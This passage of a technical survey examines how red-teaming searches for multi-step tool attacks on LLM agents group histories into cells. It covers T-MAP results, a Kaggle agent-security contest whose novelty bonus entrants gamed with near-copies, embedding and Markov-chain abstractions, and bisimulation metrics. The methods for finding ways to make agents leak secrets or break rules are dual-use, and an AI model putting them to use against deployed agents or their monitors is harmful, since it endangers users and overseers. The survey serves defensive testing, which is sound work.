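T-MAP also starts by writing one prompt for every cell, so the grid is full before the search has made any progress. In a baseline that stopped there, a GPT-5-mini agent refused 87.8% of the prompts and fully carried out the intended harm for 1.9%, or about one cell in 64. T-MAP therefore has a language model judge each trajectory on four levels (refused, error, partial success and realised) and keeps the best prompt for each cell.

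A grid full of realised attacks can still contain very little variety. The paper points out that applying different styles to the same sequence of tool calls could fill most of the grid, so it also counts the distinct tool sequences among the realised trajectories.

The experiment covered five environments: code execution, Slack, Gmail, a web browser and a file system. Each method sent 300 prompts per environment and used the same grid. Standard evolution rewrote successful prompts for other cells without analysing the trajectories, and found an average of 12.8 distinct realised sequences. T-MAP used a language model to diagnose why earlier trajectories had succeeded or failed, and recorded which tool calls had worked after which others. It found an average of 21.8. Because the grid was the same, the choice of cells can't explain the difference.

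The share of successful prompts also rose, from 32.5% to 57.8%, or from about 21 realised cells to 37 in a grid of 64. But T-MAP's 37 realised cells contain at most 21.8 distinct tool sequences on average, so at least 15 of them repeat a sequence from another cell. Both methods found about 0.6 distinct sequences per realised cell. T-MAP therefore seems to have found more kinds of trajectory mainly because it succeeded more often, and a count of filled cells overstates the variety about equally for both methods.

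The paper's results don't show clearly which part of the feedback produced the extra variety. In a separate experiment, the full method found 23.9 distinct sequences, compared with 21.4 without the record of tool transitions and 21.1 without the diagnosis. These drops of 2.5 and 2.8 are only slightly larger than the difference of 2.1 between the full method's results in the two experiments.

The record of transitions has a clearer effect on success. Without it, the share of realised attacks fell from 58.4% to 45.7%, and the share that ended in a tool error rose from 11.0% to 20.1%. The record is a very coarse abstraction of the trajectory, because it groups steps only by the previous tool and the next one. It would make a poor signature for matching, since it doesn't include whether the agent has read a secret. T-MAP uses it only to suggest what to try next, so a wrong merge can waste prompts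 but can't make the search discard a promising history.

The sequence of tools still doesn't distinguish reading public data from reading secret data, and it counts two repetitions of a harmless search as something new. The figure of 21.8 measures variety better than the number of filled cells does, but it doesn't count separate weaknesses in the agent.

### A contest that paid for new cells

Hand-designed cells can also determine who wins prize money, as in the 2026 contest on multi-step tool attacks that Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, ran. *AI Agent Security (Part 1)*, a participant's account, names OpenAI, Google and IEEE as the hosts. Entrants submitted programs that searched for violations and returned the user messages that led to each one.

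The contest used JED, a kit for testing agents offline. The installation instructions in JED's *Build Attacks, Test Guardrails, Evaluate Agents* point to the same code repository that Bhatt and colleagues give for their study. The kit includes a Go-Explore search with options for arguments, outputs and intent. According to the *Kaggle Red-Team Guide*, its evaluator replays an entrant's messages and recomputes the trace, the broken rules and the cell signature, rather than relying on the entrant's own claims of novelty.

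*Scoring*, the organisers' page on points, gives the formula:

raw score = sum of severity weights for the rules broken + 2 × number of distinct cells

Each new cell adds 2 points, an eighth of the 16 points earned by a violation of the most severe kind. The evaluator replays at most 2,000 findings per entry, which limits the cell bonus to 4,000 raw points, or 20 points on the leaderboard's scale of 0 to 1,000.

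The organisers' *Attacks Development Guide* lists ten features in the signature:

- recent tool names
- side effects and their scope
- recent sources of data
- tool outcomes
- whether the agent has read a secret file
- the number of outgoing transfers
- selected arguments
- samples of recent outputs
- a hash of the user's intent
- recent blocks by the guard

Four of the ten entries cover only recent events, so they can omit an earlier event that still matters, as the last three messages did in the table. By contrast, one early secret read affects the cell for the rest of the run. The list has no separate entry for a permission the user gave earlier. Only the hashed intent could reflect that permission, and it might not if the hash covers only recent messages.

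According to the guide, entrants' scores usually improve when successful attacks "differ in more than just superficial wording". Other kinds of changes can be superficial too. The participant found that changing an argument so that it fell into another bucket earned a new cell, even though the agent took the same action for the same reason. Rewording the message earned nothing, which is a little surprising because the signature includes a hash of the user's intent. The kit may simplify messages before hashing them, which would remove small changes in wording.

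In *AI Agent Security (Part 2)*, the same participant reports an entry with about 620 near-copies of one single-step violation. Each copy earned 18 points, 2 from the new-cell bonus and 16 for breaking the rule again, so removing the bonus would have left most of the reward for copying in place. The participant also argues that the scoring discouraged the multi-step attacks the contest was about, because a longer trajectory took more of the limited replay time but earned no more for breaking the same rule.

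Gray Swan's *agent red teaming* contest is stricter about repetition and gives an entrant no extra points for breaking the same behaviour on the same model a second time. In effect, each pair of a behaviour and a model is one cell. Near-copies therefore earn nothing, but neither does a completely different attack that produces the same behaviour, even though a developer may need to fix it separately.

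Repetition can also cause problems after the search, when developers use its results to train the agent. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports that training on more prompt-injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times. Developers should therefore group the violations by what the agent did wrong before training on them. This grouping may need a different signature from the one that guided the search.

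## Abstractions learned from data

A hand-designed signature can contain only the features the tester thought of. A learned abstraction instead gets its features from recorded runs, by training on an objective such as predicting the next tool output. If merging two histories doesn't worsen performance on the objective, training can merge them even when only one can lead to a violation. The choice of objective therefore matters more than the kind of model or program that computes the abstraction.

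### Text embeddings and clustering

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. To make cells, a tester can embed the histories from a sample of runs and group them with a clustering algorithm. A common one, k-means, places k centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from the vectors to their nearest centres. Each new history then goes into the cell of its nearest centre. "Delete the file" and "Please delete the file" will usually share a cell, whereas hashed signatures may separate them.

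Texts with opposite meanings can also have similar vectors. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that embedding models learn what words mean from the words around them, and a sentence and its negation tend to appear in similar contexts. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grants that differ only in the words "very well". Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, is 0.96. Negating one sentence raises it to 0.98, so any similarity threshold that merges the two paraphrases also merges the contradiction. This is only one example, but *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) found that most general-purpose embedding models failed a similar test.

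*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested small embedding models more systematically. Each test consists of an English sentence, a slightly altered version and a translation of the original. A model passes if it places the translation closer to the original than to the altered version. No model passed every test. Of the four kinds of change, negation was the easiest, and models did worse when a word was replaced by its opposite or a broader term, or when two participants swapped roles. The role swap most resembles a changed recipient, since it turns "Alice sent Bob the file" into "Bob sent Alice the file".

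Accuracy also fell by 15–16% between single sentences and paragraphs, although only one sentence in each paragraph had changed, and agent histories are usually much longer than a paragraph. The exact failure rates may not carry over to searches in one language, because these tests also require the model to match a translation. But *Sentence Smith* (2025), which used only English, also found that the models often failed on negations and opposites. The model that ranked best for its size on a popular leaderboard came 20th in that test, so a general ranking isn't a reliable way for a tester to choose an embedding model.

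Numbers are even harder. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 models a question such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number. The correct answer should be closer to the question, and guessing would be right half the time:

| Whole numbers in the answers | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| One digit | 55.9% | 62.5% |
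| Two digits | 52.5% | 55.2% |
| Three digits | 50.6% | 53.9% |
| Four digits | 50.0% | 52.3% |

These results show that distance is almost useless for telling which side of a limit a large number is on. The two answers may still have different vectors, but clustering uses only distance, so a tester with a $10,000 transfer limit can't rely on clusters to separate a total of $9,000 from one of $6,000.

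Averaging makes small changes even less visible. If the tester embeds each message as a vector of length 1 and averages the vectors over a history of 20 messages, changing one message moves the average by at most 2/20 = 0.1, while changing the topic of ten messages can move it by up to 1. The clusters will then mostly reflect the topic. Rare kinds of history are also unlikely to get their own centre, since they add little to the total that k-means minimises.

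With the toy agent that needs permission to post outside, this can make the search miss the violation. After the agent reads a secret, the user may write either "You may post outside" or "You may not post outside". If these two histories share a cell and the search reaches the prohibition first, it drops the history with the permission. A safer design uses embeddings only to group messages by wording, and records permissions, recipients, amounts and the monitor's state as exact fields.

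### Labels from a language model

A language model can read a step and label it, which should preserve more of its meaning than a distance between vectors. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, combined such labels with an algorithm that learns a Markov chain. They studied an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable computers, and recorded 20 runs of up to 20 turns on each of 12 machines. Their method has four steps:

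1. A language model reads the runs and proposes categories for the actions and their results.
2. The model merges categories with similar meanings.
3. It goes through each run again and labels every step with one action category and one result category.
4. An algorithm called Alergia arranges the labelled runs in a tree, in which runs share a branch for as long as their labels agree. It then merges points in the tree if the runs continue from them in similar ways.

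The states of the resulting chain can serve as cells. The search finds the current cell by labeling each new step and following the matching transition. A cell can depend on much earlier events. For example, if a confirmation changes what the agent does ten steps later, Alergia can keep the confirmed and unconfirmed histories in separate states throughout, even when their latest labels are the same.

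However, Alergia can only separate histories whose labels differ, because histories with identical sequences of labels start at the same point in the tree and the algorithm never splits a point. Suppose the language model merges "read the salary list" and "read the canteen menu" into "read an internal file". The histories (*secret*) and (*public*) then share a cell, and the search can drop the secret read. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues wanted short labels that reveal the agent's strategy, and such labels may omit distinctions that matter to a safety rule but not to the strategy. A tester can add the monitor's state to each label, but also has to make sure the labels record permissions.

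Alergia also merges points when it has too little data to tell them apart. Its standard test compares how often a given label follows each point. If the runs visited the points n₁ and n₂ times, the test treats the two frequencies as different only if the gap between them is larger than

√(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

where α sets how strict the test is. With α = 0.05 and ten visits to each point, the gap has to exceed 0.86. An agent that never complies at one point and complies 80% of the time at the other would pass as the same. With 1,000 visits to each, the gap still has to exceed 0.09, so the test can't separate an agent that complies 2% of the time from one that never does. With 20 runs per machine, most points beyond the first few steps will have only a handful of visits.

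The chains nevertheless kept a lot of useful information. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used them to guide two weaker models. After each step, the weaker model labelled what had happened, and a program followed the chain and suggested the next action. Over 60 runs, success rose from 5.0% to 28.3% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 1.7% to 38.3% for one with 14 billion. When the models instead received a description of the most common successful path in advance, they succeeded in only 1.7% and 11.7% of runs, which suggests that much of the benefit came from tracking the current state. But every recorded run ended with a label for success or failure, so the chains had direct information about the outcome of interest. They would have no such information about a violation that never occurred in the recorded runs.

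A safety search should also use the full chain, not a simplified diagram of it. To explain how the agent succeeded, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced chains of 57 and 41 states to 7 states each. They kept only the shortest paths to success in the larger chain, while in the smaller one they kept the most likely transitions from each state and merged states that formed loops. They warn that merging can hide important steps, and one of their merged groups included a file read that was important to success. Keeping only likely transitions is even worse for a safety search, since violations often depend on unlikely ones.

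### Summaries that preserve competence

Chittepu and colleagues, whose short programs replace an agent's history, used task success as their objective. Each program φ computes a new state from the previous state, the latest observation and the action before it:

sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁)

The program never goes back to the full history, so it can't recover a fact after dropping it.

A language model writes the programs, and an evolutionary search improves them by changing one program or combining two. To evaluate a program, the team runs the agent on training tasks, showing it only the program's state. They accept the program if success falls by at most a tenth compared with the full history and the state is shorter than that of a simple starting program. Among acceptable programs, they prefer those with shorter states. When a program fails, they call the model again to compare the runs and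 look for missing information. They instruct it not to recommend matching the full-history agent's actions, because there may be many ways to complete a task.

The best programs cut the agent's input by up to 57% on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, compared with 71% on ALFWorld's household tasks. Over three rounds of 254 new tasks, the agent succeeded 81.9% of the time with the programs and 80.2% with the full history. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.8 to +5.3 percentage points, so the team detected no systematic loss.

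A search could use these states as cells, merging two histories whenever the program returns the same state for both. For simple household tasks, the state records the agent's location, the object it holds, the places it has searched and the current phase of the task, and these states would make sensible cells. But for two of the ten kinds of task, the best program stored the last 40 steps, so nearly every history would get its own cell.

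Chittepu and colleagues compare three criteria for a good summary. Let J_full be the probability of success with the full history, J_φ the probability with the program's state, and δ the largest acceptable error.

- *Behaviour matching* requires B(φ) ≤ δ. At each step, it compares the agent's action probabilities given the full history with those given the state, and measures the largest difference for any set of actions. B(φ) is the sum of the average differences over all steps.
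- *Performance matching* requires |J_full − J_φ| ≤ δ. The agent may act differently as long as it succeeds about as often.
- *One-sided performance* requires J_full − J_φ ≤ δ. The agent may also succeed more often than before.

They prove that

J_full − J_φ ≤ |J_full − J_φ| ≤ B(φ)

Any program that satisfies behaviour matching also satisfies performance matching, and any program that satisfies performance matching also satisfies the one-sided performance criterion. The one-sided criterion was chosen because it allows the smallest states.

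Only behaviour matching limits how much the rate of violations can change, which is the important difference for safety. The paper states its result for task success, but the same proof works for any yes-or-no property of a finished run, including whether it contains a violation. The probability of a violation can therefore change by at most B(φ). Suppose an agent with its full history completes 90% of its tasks and never posts a secret outside. Given the compact state a program produces, it still completes 90% but posts a secret outside in 30% of runs. That program satisfies both performance criteria perfectly. One-sided performance would also accept a program that raises success by dropping the user's instruction not to use outside services.

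Even behaviour matching isn't enough for a search. B(φ) is an average over the histories that occur in ordinary tasks, which may be very different from those that an adversarial search produces. It also compares only the agent's actions, so a program may still drop a fact that affects the monitor's verdict. The agent in a safety test still reads its full history, so text that the program dropped can influence its next action, even though two histories that differ only in that text share a cell.

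One of the household programs removes most of its record of the places searched once the agent has cleaned an object and put it away. A similar program for an office agent could hide a violation by deleting the names of the files read once the agent has finished its report. The search could then treat a history in which the agent read a secret file as equivalent to one in which it read only public files.

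Testers also can't find the important fields just by reading the agent's reasoning. In the cleaning task, the agent never explicitly mentioned the flags that recorded which objects were clean. Yet hiding the flags cut the agent's success rate from 73% to 4%, because it kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps.

### Kinematic inseparability

Task success is a poor guide to situations that an agent rarely reaches on ordinary tasks. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) instead uses an objective designed for reaching every part of an unfamiliar environment. In a safety search, the tester chooses the actions, and the agent and its tools are the environment. The paper assumes that a limited number of hidden states produce everything the tester observes.

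Their algorithm, HOMER, merges observations that are *kinematically inseparable*, which means that they have the same past and future transitions. For two observations x₁ and x₂, the conditions are

P(x, a | x₁) = P(x, a | x₂)

T(x″ | x₁, a′) = T(x″ | x₂, a′)

The first line means that the previous observation x and turn a have the same probabilities whether the tester arrived at x₁ or x₂, regardless of how the tester chose earlier turns. The second line means that each turn a′ leads to each next observation x″ with the same probability from x₁ as from x₂.

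HOMER learns these groups by training a classifier to recognise real transitions. It records triples (x, a, x′) of an observation, a turn and the next observation. In half of the examples, it replaces x′ with the end of another recorded transition. The best possible classifier gives each triple the probability

T(x′ | x, a) / (T(x′ | x, a) + ρ(x′))

of being real, where ρ(x′) is how often x′ occurs in the data. The classifier has to reduce each observation to one of N codes before it decides. If the best classifier gives two values of x′ the same code, they have the same ratio T/ρ for every x and a, and therefore the same past.

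For each code, HOMER then learns a policy for choosing turns that reaches that code as often as possible. It uses these policies to collect data one step further into the run, and repeats the process. Misra and colleagues prove that, with high probability, for every hidden state HOMER finds a policy that reaches it at least half as often as the best possible policy would. They tested HOMER on an artificial lock with 100 steps and ten actions per step, which random actions would open with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. HOMER learned to open it, while the best alternatives managed at most 25 steps.

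The proof depends on assumptions that agent histories often break:

| Assumption | Does it hold for an agent? |
|---|---|
| Each observation can come from only one hidden state | Often true of a full history, but not of the latest message alone |
| There are finitely many hidden states, and N codes are enough to separate them | Not if behaviour depends on an unlimited sum or on exact wording |
| Some policy reaches each hidden state reasonably often | Not if the agent almost never complies with a necessary request |
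| The classifier and policies can represent the right answers | Unknown for long texts |

Using full histories as observations satisfies the first assumption, but then no two histories of the same length have the same future, because each next history contains the one before it. The definition therefore merges no histories, except possibly at the final step. If the tester uses only the latest message and tool output, a reply such as "Done" may follow both confirmed and unconfirmed histories, and the assumption fails. HOMER needs a summary that is shorter than the history but still determines the hidden state, and finding one is much of the problem of choosing an abstraction.

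The guarantee is also expensive. Ignoring constants and logarithms, one term in the number of runs it requires is

N⁸ · A⁴ · H / η³

where A is the number of possible turns, H is the length of a run, and η is the highest probability with which any policy can reach the least accessible state. With N = 10, A = 5, H = 10 and η = 1, this is already about 600 billion. If the agent complies with a necessary request only 2% of the time and each run allows one attempt, η is at most 0.02 and the term grows another 125,000-fold. Misra and colleagues did not try to minimise the exponents, and their experiment needed fewer than 10 million runs, so the method may work where the proof promises nothing.

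Misra and colleagues show that merging observations with the same past is enough for exploration, even if their futures differ. A refusal and a compliance that follow the same history and turn can have exactly the same past. Their algorithm, HOMER, can safely merge them because it reruns its policy each time it returns to a state, so it will sometimes get the compliance. An archive search that keeps one representative will probably store the refusal and then drop the compliance. It should therefore merge only observations that also have the same future, or redraw its representatives often.

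Misra and colleagues also explain why training a small code to reconstruct its input can fail. In their example, each observation contains one bit for the hidden state and many random bits, but the code can store only one bit. Suppose the state bit records whether the user has given permission, which is true in 10% of histories. If the code doesn't store this bit, guessing "no permission" is wrong 10% of the time, while guessing a random bit is wrong half the time. Storing a random bit therefore reduces the error more. In agent histories, arbitrary details of wording could take up the code's limited space in the same way.

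### What the tester cannot influence

Web pages and tool outputs contain plenty of changing details, such as timestamps and advertisements, that multiply the number of cells. *Inverse-dynamics* objectives remove such details by training an abstraction to work out which action caused a change. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, use two observations that are k steps apart and predict the first action between them. They minimise

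−log P(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ); k)

where f is the abstraction. Among the abstractions that predict equally well, they look for the one with the fewest states. In a safety search, aₜ is a tester's turn. The abstraction has to keep the effects of the tester's turns, because these show which turn the tester chose, but it can drop anything unrelated to them.

Lamb and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that moved between nine positions in front of a television and flashing lights. From 14,000 images, the method learned the nine positions and ignored the background. A version that used only consecutive images merged three distant positions, which is why the method also uses images further apart in time.

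A safety rule can depend on facts that this objective drops. Suppose an agent is allowed to export a customer's records only until the contract ends, but exports them on request whatever the date. The tester cannot change the date, and the date does not affect how the agent responds. The abstraction therefore puts histories from before and after the end of the contract in the same cell, although exporting the records is a violation only afterwards. The abstraction can also drop the customer's identity. If the test set-up assigns a customer at random and the agent treats all customers alike, the abstraction need not record which customer refused consent.

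If the agent responded differently on different dates, the date would affect what the tester's turns do, so the objective would favour keeping it. A tester can also let the search choose the date and the customer, or add them to the cell as separate fields.

The formal guarantee again needs strong assumptions. Lamb and colleagues require that the part of the environment the tester controls is deterministic and has finitely many states, and that the training data covers it well. They also require that every state be reachable from every other, which excludes irreversible changes. Within a run, an agent can't undo reading a secret, but the tester can get round this by counting a restart as one of the turns. An agent that refuses a request on one attempt and grants it on the next still violates the determinism assumption.

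Lamb and colleagues point out that objectives like HOMER's can keep irrelevant details, such as the positions of cars on the other side of a divided road. In a safety search, these details waste budget on extra cells. But dropping a relevant detail, such as the date, can make the search discard the only history that leads to a violation. Keeping a detail is therefore usually the smaller risk when a tester is unsure whether it matters.

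### Few violations in the training data

An objective can preserve a distinction only if that distinction makes a difference in the training data. Suppose the preparation for a violation occurs in one ordinary run in 10,000. ATLAS used 20 runs for each machine, and a sample of that size has a 99.8% chance of containing no example. Chittepu and colleagues used 5,948 runs in their searches for programs across ten kinds of task, and even a sample of that size would have a 55% chance of containing none.

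Training an abstraction to predict everything that happens next doesn't remove this problem. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) studies *causal states*, which group histories with the same probabilities for every possible future. This is the coarsest grouping that loses no predictive information, and it would separate histories after which the agent sometimes complies from those after which it never does. But the paper approximates causal states with a neural network trained on its average prediction error, which rare events have little effect on. Suppose an agent complies with a request 2% of the time after half of its histories and never after the others. Knowing which half a history belongs to improves the prediction by only about 0.01 bits per request. The wording of an ordinary reply can easily contain hundreds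 of bits of information, so a network with limited capacity can reduce its error much more by modeling the wording.

The search then deliberately leads the agent into situations that the training data doesn't cover. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, give a bound on how much the predictions of a learned abstraction can deteriorate in a new environment. The average error in predicting the next abstract state is at most

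δ + 2L · W

where δ is the largest expected error in the original environment, L limits how sharply the next abstract state can change with the current one, and W is the distance between the two distributions of abstract states. With δ = 0.01, L = 1 and W = 0.2, the bound rises from 0.01 to 0.41. A small value of W may still give false confidence, because the abstraction determines how it is measured. If the abstraction maps every history to the same state, both W and the prediction error are zero, although it has merged every violation with harmless histories.

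Most of these abstractions also give no warning when a history is unlike the training data. K-means assigns every history to its nearest centre, however far away that is. Chittepu and colleagues' programs match particular phrases in the tool outputs, such as those reporting where the agent has arrived. If a planted output uses different words, a program may leave its state unchanged, and the search would treat the history as already seen. With a learned Markov chain, the tester can see when a new label has no transition. The tester can open a new cell when this happens, when a vector is unusually far from every centre, or when none of a program's phrases match.

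Training data can also become outdated when developers replace the agent's model. Chittepu and colleagues evolved programs with GPT-5.6 Luna and used them unchanged with Qwen-3.5-397B. On 202 household tasks, Qwen's success rate was 1.5 percentage points lower with the programs than with its full history (confidence interval −5.9 to +2.5). This is a good result for task success, but the team warns that a program made for one model may omit information that another uses. For instance, a new model might refuse a request because of an earlier message that had no effect on the old one.

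Adding known violations to the data helps, but the training target still has to include the events that lead up to them. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues give the example of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward, but predicting future rewards also requires their speeds. Similarly, a classifier trained to predict only whether the toy agent has already broken its rule has the same flaw as the monitor's states, because it can merge (*secret*) with (*secret*, *confirm*). A better target is whether a violation occurs within the next few turns, with training runs in which the tester tries those turns.

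HOMER reduces the mismatch between training and search by exploring with its current abstraction, training on the new data and then exploring further. A tester can do the same with any of these methods by adding histories from the search to the training set. These should include the histories that the search dropped, because a wrong merge removes the examples that could reveal the error.

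## Abstractions built on bisimulation

An abstraction trained on tool outputs or task success preserves the facts behind a violation only if they also help with that objective. A tester can instead aim directly for bisimulation, which merges histories only if they get the same verdict and every turn leads them to histories that are also merged. Given a complete description of what a system can do, an algorithm can compute the coarsest grouping that meets this condition. Nobody can write such a description for a language model, so researchers estimate distances between states from data. These distances work poorly when rewards are rare, which is a serious problem when the reward is a violation nobody has seen yet.

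### Partition refinement

The standard algorithm, partition refinement, starts by grouping histories into classes by the monitor's verdict. It then looks for a turn that leads some members of a class to one class and the rest to another, splits the class accordingly, and repeats until no such turn remains.

The toy agent that refuses to post outside until the user confirms has four kinds of harmless history: those with only a read of a secret, only a confirmation, both, or neither.

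| Round | Classes | Reason for the split |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {neither, read, confirmed, both}, {violated} | The monitor's verdict |
| 1 | {neither, read, confirmed}, {both}, {violated} | *outside* breaks the rule only from "both" |
| 2 | {neither}, {read}, {confirmed}, {both}, {violated} | *confirm* leads from "read" to "both", and *secret* leads from "confirmed" to "both" |
| 3 | No change | Every class now holds a single situation |

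Each round of refinement extends the comparison by one turn. After k rounds, two histories are in the same class exactly when every sequence of up to k further turns gets the same verdict after either history. If an agent needs ten preparatory steps before a forbidden act, refinement therefore takes ten rounds.

The algorithm also ignores irrelevant details. Recording whether the agent has read the public file increases the number of harmless situations from four to eight, but refinement still ends with the same five classes because having read the file never affects which class a turn leads to.

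To run the algorithm, the tester needs a complete list of situations and the result of every turn from each. With a random agent, the algorithm must compare probabilities, which makes it as brittle as exact lumpability. Slight numerical differences can produce vastly different partitions (*Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, 2012).

### When a written policy decides what is allowed

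The exact condition can be met if a written policy and the tools' code determine which runs are acceptable. *Stateful CARS* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) uses it in a customer-service workflow with five actions: authenticate the customer, check who owns the order, read a record, give a refund, and stop. A valid run gives exactly one refund within six actions, after authenticating the customer, reading at least one record and confirming that the customer owns the order. Only 60 of the 5,461 possible action sequences are valid.

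The system draws valid runs from a language model without distorting their relative probabilities. To avoid dead ends, it stores *certificates*. Each certificate pairs an abstract state with a sequence of actions and proves that no valid run can continue from that state with those actions. A certificate found after one history applies to every history that maps to the same abstract state.

Shihab and colleagues require a bisimulation, with the agent's actions in place of the tester's turns. The abstract state includes the number of actions left, for the same reason that cells in a search with a turn limit must include the remaining turns. They compared several abstractions by checking every possible run:

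| Abstraction | Classes | Valid runs it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Full state | 572 | None |
| Coarser version made by hand | 256 | None |
| The one they used | 197 | None |
| Coarsest safe version | 21 | None |
| Version without the result of the ownership check | 133 | All |

The faulty abstraction has six times as many classes as the coarsest safe one, so an abstraction can have many classes and still merge too much.

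With certificates shared between histories, the store levelled off at 45 certificates, whether the system produced 50 valid runs or 1,500. It kept growing and reached about 450 when Shihab and colleagues tied each certificate to the history where they had proved it. Sharing also reduced the sampling steps per valid run from 71.5 to 18.7 in the small experiment and from 14.0 to 11.0 in the large one.

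These figures compare Stateful CARS with ordinary CARS, the earlier method it extends. Ordinary CARS stores complete histories. It needed slightly fewer steps (6.9 against 7.4) but about six times the storage, so the main practical advantage of Stateful CARS is lower memory use.

A certificate is safe only if its proof holds for every case the abstract state allows. Before the ownership check, the order may belong to the customer or to somebody else, and a continuation that fails in one case may be valid in the other. In a second workflow with 1,300 possible histories, Shihab and colleagues issued certificates based only on the case at hand, and 16 of 1,052 were wrong. A tester makes the same mistake by ruling out a turn for a whole cell after it fails from one representative.

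### How far this covers the agent

The equivalence in Stateful CARS covers the policy and the tools but not the model's probabilities. Two histories share an abstract state if the same action sequences would be valid after both, even if the model is more likely to produce those sequences after one than after the other. The system therefore gives the model the full history at every step and never transfers the model's probabilities from one history to another.

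A safety search could use the same construction, with a rule violation as the outcome to preserve. If no sequence of agent actions can break the rule from some abstract state, the search can drop every history in that state, whatever the model would do next. If some sequence can, the construction does not justify merging the histories, because the model may be willing to break the rule after only one of them. The search could therefore drop histories in which a posting tool will reject outside posts until the user confirms them, but not those in which only the model's learned refusal prevents such posts.

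Keeping the model's full history takes a lot of computation. In a test by Shihab and colleagues with three possible actions, the exact calculation visited 63 points for runs of four steps and 398,587 for runs of twelve. When the model's choices depended only on a small state, the count rose from 12 to 36. The answer was wrong in all five tests when the choices depended on the whole history but the calculation still tracked only the small state.

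The exact calculation was impossible with a live agent because tool arguments can be any text. The live version instead blocked calls that resembled earlier failures, without proving that those calls would fail again. With blocking, the number of retail tasks solved out of 15 rose from seven to eight for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fell from three to one for Claude Haiku 3. These changes are too small to show an effect in either direction.

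### From equivalence to distance

A *bisimulation metric* replaces the yes-or-no question of whether two states are equivalent with a distance. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, define it for decision problems with rewards. In a safety search, the states are histories h and h′, the actions are the tester's turns u, and the reward r can be 1 for a turn that produces a violation and 0 otherwise:

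d(h, h′) = max over u of [ c_R · |r(h, u) − r(h′, u)| + c_T · K(P(h, u), P(h′, u)) ]

The first term is the difference in expected immediate reward. In the second, P(h, u) is the probability distribution over the next histories, and K is the Kantorovich distance between two such distributions. This distance is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The weight c_T is below 1 and discounts later differences.

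Since d appears on both sides, the tester computes it by starting with a distance of zero for every pair and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Ferns and colleagues prove that this converges to a distance that is zero exactly for bisimilar states. When c_R and c_T add up to at most 1, the error after n rounds is at most c_Tⁿ, so with c_T = 0.9, 44 rounds guarantee an error below 0.01. The computation per round grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of states, which is nearly 3 trillion for the 1,300 histories above.

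The toy agent with confirmations shows how the recursion works. Let c_R = 1 and c_T = 0.9, and let a run end at its first violation. (A different c_R only changes the scale.) To compare (*secret*, *confirm*) with (*secret*):

1. The turn *outside* earns a reward of 1 after the first history and 0 after the second.
2. The first run is now over, while the second can still reach a violation in two more turns. The distance between these two situations is 0.9.
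3. The total is 1 + 0.9 · 0.9 = 1.81.

The histories (*secret*) and (*confirm*) are also far apart. The turn *confirm* leads the first to (*secret*, *confirm*) but makes no difference to the second, and the resulting histories are again 1.81 apart. The distance between (*secret*) and (*confirm*) is therefore 0.9 · 1.81, or about 1.63. The search could safely merge them, since both are two turns from a violation, but the metric keeps them apart because the next turn toward a violation is different for each.

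Rosas describes a looser comparison that pairs each turn after one history with the most similar turn after the other. Applied throughout the recursion, it pairs *confirm* after (*secret*) with *secret* after (*confirm*), so the distance between the two histories drops to zero. The looser comparison is still safe for a search that tries every turn. For the agent that needs ten preparations in any order, it would give 11 ordinary cells instead of 1,024.

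Such savings depend on symmetry, and real agents may not treat their preparations alike. In *Realizable Abstractions*, Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) argue that bisimulation and its relatives mainly capture symmetries and features that can be left out. They propose a looser relation, which requires that if the abstract model has a likely move from one cell to another, the real system can reproduce it with high probability and in few steps. An archive search needs much the same property, but their method takes the cells as given.

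### Distances from samples

With many possible turns, even the maximum in the definition is hard to compute. In 2020 Castro replaced it with an average over the turns that a particular policy chooses. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, write this *policy-relative* distance as

d_π(h, h′) = |r_π(h) − r_π(h′)| + γ · K(P_π(h), P_π(h′))

where π is the policy, the subscript marks averages over its choices, and γ plays the role of c_T.

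The Kantorovich distance is a second obstacle, because it requires whole distributions and a tester has only samples. MICo (Castro et al., 2021) avoids it by independently sampling a next state for each of the two states being compared and using the average distance between the samples. Abichandani et al. explain that this can give a state a positive distance from itself, since two next states sampled from the same state may differ.

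When the distance compares independent draws, a random agent's history can be at a positive distance from itself. Suppose complying and refusing lead to situations at distance 1, and γ = 0.9. If the agent complies half the time after some history, two draws differ half the time, so the history is 0.45 from itself. A history after which the agent complies 2% of the time is only 0.018 from one after which it never complies. A tester who merges histories less than 0.05 apart would merge these last two but keep two copies of the first apart.

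Subtracting the average of the two self-distances removes the noise but shrinks rare differences further. If the agent complies with probability p after one history and q after the other, the remaining distance is 0.9 · (p − q)², which is 0.00036 when p is 2% and q is 0%.

### Measuring consistency: Recursive Semantic Divergence

Abichandani and colleagues adapted MICo to language-model agents that have no reward. Their Recursive Semantic Divergence (RSD) replaces the difference in reward with a score for how far two agent actions contradict each other. The score is 0 if each action implies the other, 1 if they contradict, and 0.5 otherwise, as judged by GPT-4.1. A small neural network then learns to predict how much contradiction will follow from an embedding of the history, with each later step counting 0.8 times as much as the one before.

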